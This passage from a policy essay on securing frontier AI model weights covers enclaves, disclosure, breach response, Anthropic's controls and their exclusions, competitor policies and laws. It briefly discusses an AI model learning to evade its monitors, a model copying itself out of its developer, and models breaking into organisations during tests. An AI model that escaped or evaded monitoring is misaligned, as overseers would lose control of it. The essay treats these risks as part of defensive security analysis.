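For most tests, the developer can run the model on its own machines, give named people access for a fixed period and record everything they do, so the evaluator doesn't need a copy of the weights. But the evaluator may not want the developer to see its questions, since the developer could train the next model to answer them.

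Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running such tests inside a hardware enclave. The enclave would run only code both sides had approved, so the evaluator couldn't copy the weights and the developer couldn't read the questions. Attestation could also show that the model under test was the one in service. They propose this for governments that distrust each other, but it would suit companies too. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

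### Scrutiny and secrecy

The public needs to know whether a restricted model is secure, but publishing the details could help a thief. One solution is to show sensitive material to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in this way. The reviewers read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every conclusion that depended on evidence the public couldn't see.

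Outside review works only if the reviewers can object to what the company hides. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would make misuse easier or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It gave METR all the removed text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

Reviewers can also test security directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Anthropic left its monitoring system's specific weaknesses out of the public version of the August report to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. This is sensible because a model trained on them could learn to avoid the monitors.

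Other omissions are harder to justify. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the August report, and its review criticized the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a more general description. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report anyway. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about its three test incidents, including whether there were any others and how close a model came to obtaining funds.

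A company can answer questions like these without giving a thief much help. A thief would also gain little from learning how long an intruder went unnoticed, how many outside companies hold the weights or which attackers the defences are meant to stop. But a list of unmonitored machines would help an intruder far more than it would inform the public. The developer should publish the first kind of information and show the second only to vetted reviewers.

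### What remains possible after a leak

Nobody can retrieve every copy of stolen weights. In its August report, Anthropic argued that if one of its models copied itself out of the company, the harm would probably be limited. thezvi rejected that argument and saw no reason to assume that Model 2's escape would turn out well. After a theft or escape, the developer can still affect how many people get a copy and how well their targets are prepared.

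The developer should first cut off the thief's route and find out exactly what was taken. Stopping a transfer partway is worthwhile because a thief with half of the layers may not have a working model. If the thief has only an encrypted file, the developer can still try to keep the key from him. A forensic watermark may show which host lost the copy. That host's other systems then need checking before it receives another model.

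The next steps depend on who has the weights. If they are on a public website, withholding the model only puts defenders at a disadvantage, so the developer should quickly give many more defenders hosted access and tell software makers which known flaws to repair first. If one state has the weights and is keeping them secret, defenders still need help, but publishing the weights would make them available to criminals too. The developer can widen hosted access instead.

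Hardware also limits who can run a large model. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 14 chips if each has 150 gigabytes of memory. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $28 an hour, which a criminal could easily afford. Cloud companies could refuse to run the stolen file, though that wouldn't stop a state with its own chips. They couldn't rely on recognising the file's digital fingerprint, because changing a single weight changes it, so they would also have to watch for suspicious customers.

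These measures help much less if the danger is biological. The developer can warn health agencies and companies that make DNA to order, but nearly all of the protection has to come from preventing the leak.

Responding to a breach also takes preparation. In the contractor case, Anthropic had only one route to deal with, and it contained the access within 90 minutes. After a theft of weights, a developer might need to give access to hundreds of organisations that have never used the model. The developer could vet them and set up their accounts beforehand, leave the accounts switched off, and practise turning them on within a day.

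## What developers have in place, and who should require more

A restricted model needs SL4 or SL5 to be reasonably safe from state attackers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

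Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, made a similar judgement under her own name. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's reply, which doesn't contradict the rating, was that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem.

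Rosen may have seen the same assessments as the two unnamed people, so their three accounts may not be independent. The public also doesn't know who carried out the assessments, which systems they covered or which version of RAND's benchmark they used. RAND replaced its short outline for SL3 with 262 controls in August 2026, and a developer that satisfied the outline could easily fall short of the new list. The rating is still believable because Anthropic's documents support nearly the same conclusion.

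### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten security controls for model weights, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February edition, explains how each one works:

| Control | How it works | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | The network slows large transfers out of sensitive areas | Copying terabytes unnoticed |
| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to weights | Theft by one bribed or hacked employee |
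| Software allowlist | Staff devices run only approved programs | Infecting an employee's computer |
| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with a device that works only on the genuine site | Stealing passwords through fake login pages |
| Device authorisation | Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights | Using a stolen password from another computer |
| Cloud storage restrictions | The cloud service blocks copies to outside storage | Moving weights to an unguarded location |
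| Short sessions | Privileged cloud users must log in again every hour | Using a stolen login for long |
| Network segmentation | Barriers separate more and less sensitive systems | Spreading from a minor system to an important one |
| Central monitoring | Software searches combined logs for unusual activity | Staying hidden |
| Location rules | Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks | Using stolen credentials from the attacker's own machines |

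Some of these controls are much stronger in combination. Anthropic hasn't published its egress limit, but suppose it is 10 Mbit/s and a thief steals an administrator's login. He could copy 4.5 gigabytes in a one-hour session, so he would need 28 sessions to take a trillion-parameter model compressed to 125 gigabytes, and each new login would be another chance to catch him. The combination wouldn't stop a thief who had planted software on the server, because he might never have to log in again.

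Two-person approval depends on the second person paying attention. The February report covers a different check, in which Anthropic's staff often approve commands before Claude runs them. The company found that this review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Nearly every command is harmless, so people stop looking carefully. An engineer who approves many routine requests for access to weights could also stop looking carefully.

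All ten controls are sensible, but the list leaves out important defences, including confidential computing, which protects weights in use and which RAND adds at SL4. Anthropic also sorts attacks into six categories, including compromised devices, physical attacks and supply chains, but none corresponds to RAND's category for bribery, blackmail and planted staff. Two-person approval helps against those threats, but the other nine controls mostly address hacking.

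Anthropic may have defences beyond the ten controls it lists. In October 2024, it published a non-binding plan for ASL-3, the standard that now covers its most capable models. The plan included an insider-threat programme, sweeps for listening devices, and fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if an intruder touched them (Anthropic, 2026). None of these is among the ten, but the company describes the ten as "notable" controls, so leaving the others out doesn't mean it dropped them.

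Readers also can't tell how completely the ten controls apply. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version of the August report and didn't say which six, as noted on ai.rud.is. A caveat might concern one old server that engineers are about to replace, or half of the company's machines. An attacker could use those details, but Anthropic could have said how many of the ten controls applied to every system that holds weights, which wouldn't have revealed where the gaps were.

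### The attackers Anthropic excludes

Anthropic says ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

- State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or compromised insiders.
- About ten other groups with state-level resources that can develop new attacks using zero-days.
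- Sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights.

Anthropic's documents support Rosen's view because a developer reaches SL3 only if it can probably stop insiders, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop the ones best placed to steal a model. It wrote in February that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states required more investment in security than it had yet made.

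In August Anthropic added that no leading developer met this higher bar, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic knows its own systems well, so its admission about itself is strong evidence. It knows much less about its competitors' systems, and a company that falls short has an interest in saying that everyone else does too. The Financial Times report supports the claim for OpenAI but doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI.

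### The dispute over "sophisticated insiders"

The exclusion of insiders also led to a dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping its promises. Its responsible scaling policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. It first activated ASL-3 the same month.

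The February risk report defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers any insider who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. It therefore includes a junior engineer who can request access, but may not include a highly skilled hacker elsewhere in the company who can't.

The exclusion could cover much of the risk. If 200 people could request access, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one attempt.

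The hardest case is a technician at a cloud company that hosts Claude, who can open the server but has no permission to read the weights. Whether ASL-3 covers him depends on what "access" means.

On a narrow reading, it means authorised access, so the technician isn't a sophisticated insider and Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against him. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* counts cloud companies' staff among the attackers Anthropic must stop, and expresses doubt that it can. A defender of Anthropic could accept this reading and reply that the company has checked its partners' controls and found them good enough.

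On a broad reading, anyone who can physically reach the machine has access to a system that processes weights. Anthropic would then keep its promise even if the technician could steal the model, because the promise wouldn't cover him. But the promise would be worth much less, because it would leave out most of the people who could steal the weights.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, because people "request" access through a company's permission system, which has little to do with who can enter a server room. If that reading is right, the dispute depends on how well Anthropic's hosts control their own staff, which outsiders can't check. The contractor case gives some reason for doubt, since Anthropic had relied on vendors to vet people who could reach its models. Nobody in that case obtained any weights, however.

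Anthropic may still try to stop attackers it excludes from its security promises. Two-person approval, for example, also hinders the excluded insiders. But customers and governments can rely only on what Anthropic promises, and a restricted model needs protection from the attackers those promises exclude.

### What developers have promised next

Anthropic says it aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of important security improvements by 1 July 2027, a goal it calls "leveling up across the board". In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, because it is building more of its own data centres. These additions are welcome, since the ten controls include little physical protection.

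The goal of completing a majority of the listed improvements is hard to judge from outside without knowing every item. Anthropic says, correctly, that security depends on the weakest link, which makes a majority an odd target. A company that completed 45 of 50 improvements would meet the goal, but a thief might need only one of the five remaining gaps.

The date is also late given Anthropic's forecast that its systems might automate the work of large research teams from early 2027. Anthropic lists several goals it expects to have met by then, but the security upgrade isn't among them. A model that valuable could therefore exist for several months before the company finishes the upgrade.

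Until October, the roadmap had a separate goal for "moonshot" security projects, because Anthropic might one day face "the world's best-resourced attackers". The company has built its prototypes of an isolated research environment and of inference verification, and now considers that goal broadly achieved. But the current roadmap gives no date by which the company expects to withstand such attackers.

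None of these goals binds Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls them "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. The policy behind them also changes often, with nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. thezvi expects that if a leading developer's model crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer developers to honour thresholds even then, because they set them in advance to avoid making excuses under pressure.

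In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it will maintain or improve ASL-3 security whatever other developers do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to that level unilaterally, but it has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

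SL4 may be too low for models that automate research. Anthropic wants developers of these models to show that even teams backed by top-tier states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. RAND's SL4 is meant to protect against standard state operations, but a state would probably make stealing such a model one of its few top priorities, which calls for SL5.

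Other developers have published policies too. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR counted twelve published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The versions that the main developers published in 2025 set very different targets:

- **Google DeepMind** recommended roughly SL2 for models that could help people misuse biology or mount cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it.
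- **OpenAI** tied security to its own capability ratings. A model rated "High" needed safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needed them during development. It named no RAND level.
- **Meta** promised to protect a model in its highest risk category as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.
- **xAI** aimed to stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

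None of the four policies included a commitment to reach RAND's SL5. Google DeepMind's targets are the easiest to compare with RAND's levels, but they are recommendations and don't show that the company has reached those levels. Meta's wording is the easiest to use as an excuse, because a company can call almost any expensive measure commercially impracticable.

### Whether companies can reach SL5 alone

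Rosen thinks the companies need more support from the US government, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, according to Gupta. The case for saying that they can't reach SL5 alone has four premises:

1. The best state attackers can outmatch any company.
2. Very strong security slows a developer's work.
3. A competitor that does without such security gains an advantage.
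4. Governments have information and powers that companies need and can't get elsewhere.

The first premise is sound, though money isn't the main reason. An attack in RAND's top class may cost up to $1 billion, which a company that spends billions on a model could match. But the company would still lack an intelligence agency's stock of undisclosed software flaws, its power to intercept communications, and the access it has built up over decades. A developer also has to protect every route to the weights, because an attacker needs only one.

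The second premise has less evidence behind it. Rosen says that isolating systems, tightening supply chains and restricting staff access could slow model development. This is probably true, but nobody has published a good measurement of the effect. The premise also applies much better to isolated networks than to basic measures such as hardware security keys, which add a few seconds to each login.

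Anthropic gives a version of the third premise in its policy, arguing that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose two companies are level and strong security would delay either by three months. If only one adopts it, that company falls three months behind. If a rule makes both adopt it, both lose three months but stay level. The third premise therefore supports a common rule rather than waiting. A national rule would still leave both companies behind a foreign rival that ignored it, unless better security also stopped that rival from stealing their models.

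Anthropic's argument is also about pausing, but a developer can make most security improvements without pausing. The threat from competitors is much more relevant to SL5, which would change how every researcher works.

The fourth premise is strong. A company can't easily learn which of its employees a foreign spy service has approached, or which of its suppliers that service has compromised, unless an intelligence agency tells it. A government can also vet people against secret files and punish spies.

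Governments also have secure places to run models. Anthropic already supplies special versions of Claude through Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret US government work. Every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work on an approved network. This shows that a commercial model can run under government security, at least for a small group of users, but not that a company could train its next model under the same conditions. Anthropic also said in February that it didn't monitor how people used those versions, which is a drawback of the arrangement.

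Together, the premises make it very unlikely that a company could reach SL5 without government help, but they offer little guidance on what it should do in the meantime. Anne Neuberger, who has run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and served as a US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Her opinion deserves weight because she has seen what state attackers can do, although she doesn't name any particular measure in the remarks that Gupta quotes.

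RAND's work supports her on the lower security levels. RAND thinks a developer could put the controls for SL3 in place within six to 12 months, and the two companies reportedly haven't fully reached that level. Both can find their unprotected checkpoints and test whether two-person approval works without waiting for a secret briefing. A company that has done these things also has a better claim to government help with the rest.

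Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said afterwards that a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. His comment concerned badly sealed tests rather than stolen weights, but it would be strange to hold a developer to a lower standard for protecting a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

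A government could combine help with requirements by sharing intelligence with developers on condition that they meet a minimum level of security and let outsiders test it. Anthropic isn't opposed to requirements in principle. In its policy, Anthropic says the best approach would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

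### What the law requires

The laws that apply so far require developers to have security for their weights, but not to stop any particular class of attacker.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify which attackers an adequate defence must stop, but developers who sign a voluntary code of practice must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, that developers can adapt.

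California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Each developer chooses its own level of protection, so a company that promised SL4 and reached SL3 could be in breach even though one that promised only SL2 could comply. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

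The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips for five hours would also cost $1 million. A fine of that size wouldn't persuade a company to accept months of delay, though the bad publicity might.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model and only studied it, the developer would not have to tell the state under that provision.

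New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach. Both states' laws require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither sets a minimum security level.

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, according to the company's page on its voluntary commitments. Its scaling policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and other documents address laws such as SB 53. The exclusions in ASL-3 therefore don't show whether Anthropic is complying with the law.

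Congress could also replace the state laws with a national one. Anthropic argues that Congress should do so only if the national rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures the company has proposed against catastrophic risks. Without this condition, a weak national law could remove the state requirements and put little in their place.

### Who checks

None of these laws requires developers to have outsiders regularly try to steal their weights. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, and California's attorney general can sue a developer. Both powers are useful after something has gone wrong. But an investigator who reads a company's framework may learn only that the company has followed its own procedures.

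Developers have arranged some outside checks themselves. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme with established standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors can assess whether it meets them, but meeting them doesn't show which attackers the company can stop. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, which is closer to a real test but covers only one defence. Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested expert review each risk report once its models can automate research, but reading about a control doesn't show whether it works.

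Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. The company said it planned to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who would pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they could assess models' capabilities and safety measures, Daily Sabah reported. These evaluators could also assess weight security.

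The most useful check on the security of model weights would be an attempted theft. A government could require each developer to place a dummy file, the same size as its best model and under the same protection, on every system that holds real weights. Independent testers would try to copy the file using the resources and AI tools available to a stated class of attacker. The regulator would see the full results, and the public would learn which class of attacker the developer had stopped and how long any successful theft went unnoticed.

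Such tests would be much better at checking SL3 than SL5, because testers can't lawfully blackmail an engineer and few could imitate a state that had spent years placing people inside a supplier. They would still find faults that nobody inside the company had thought to look for. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said Anthropic had found the break-ins that occurred during its tests "because they started looking for them", Gallagher and colleagues reported.
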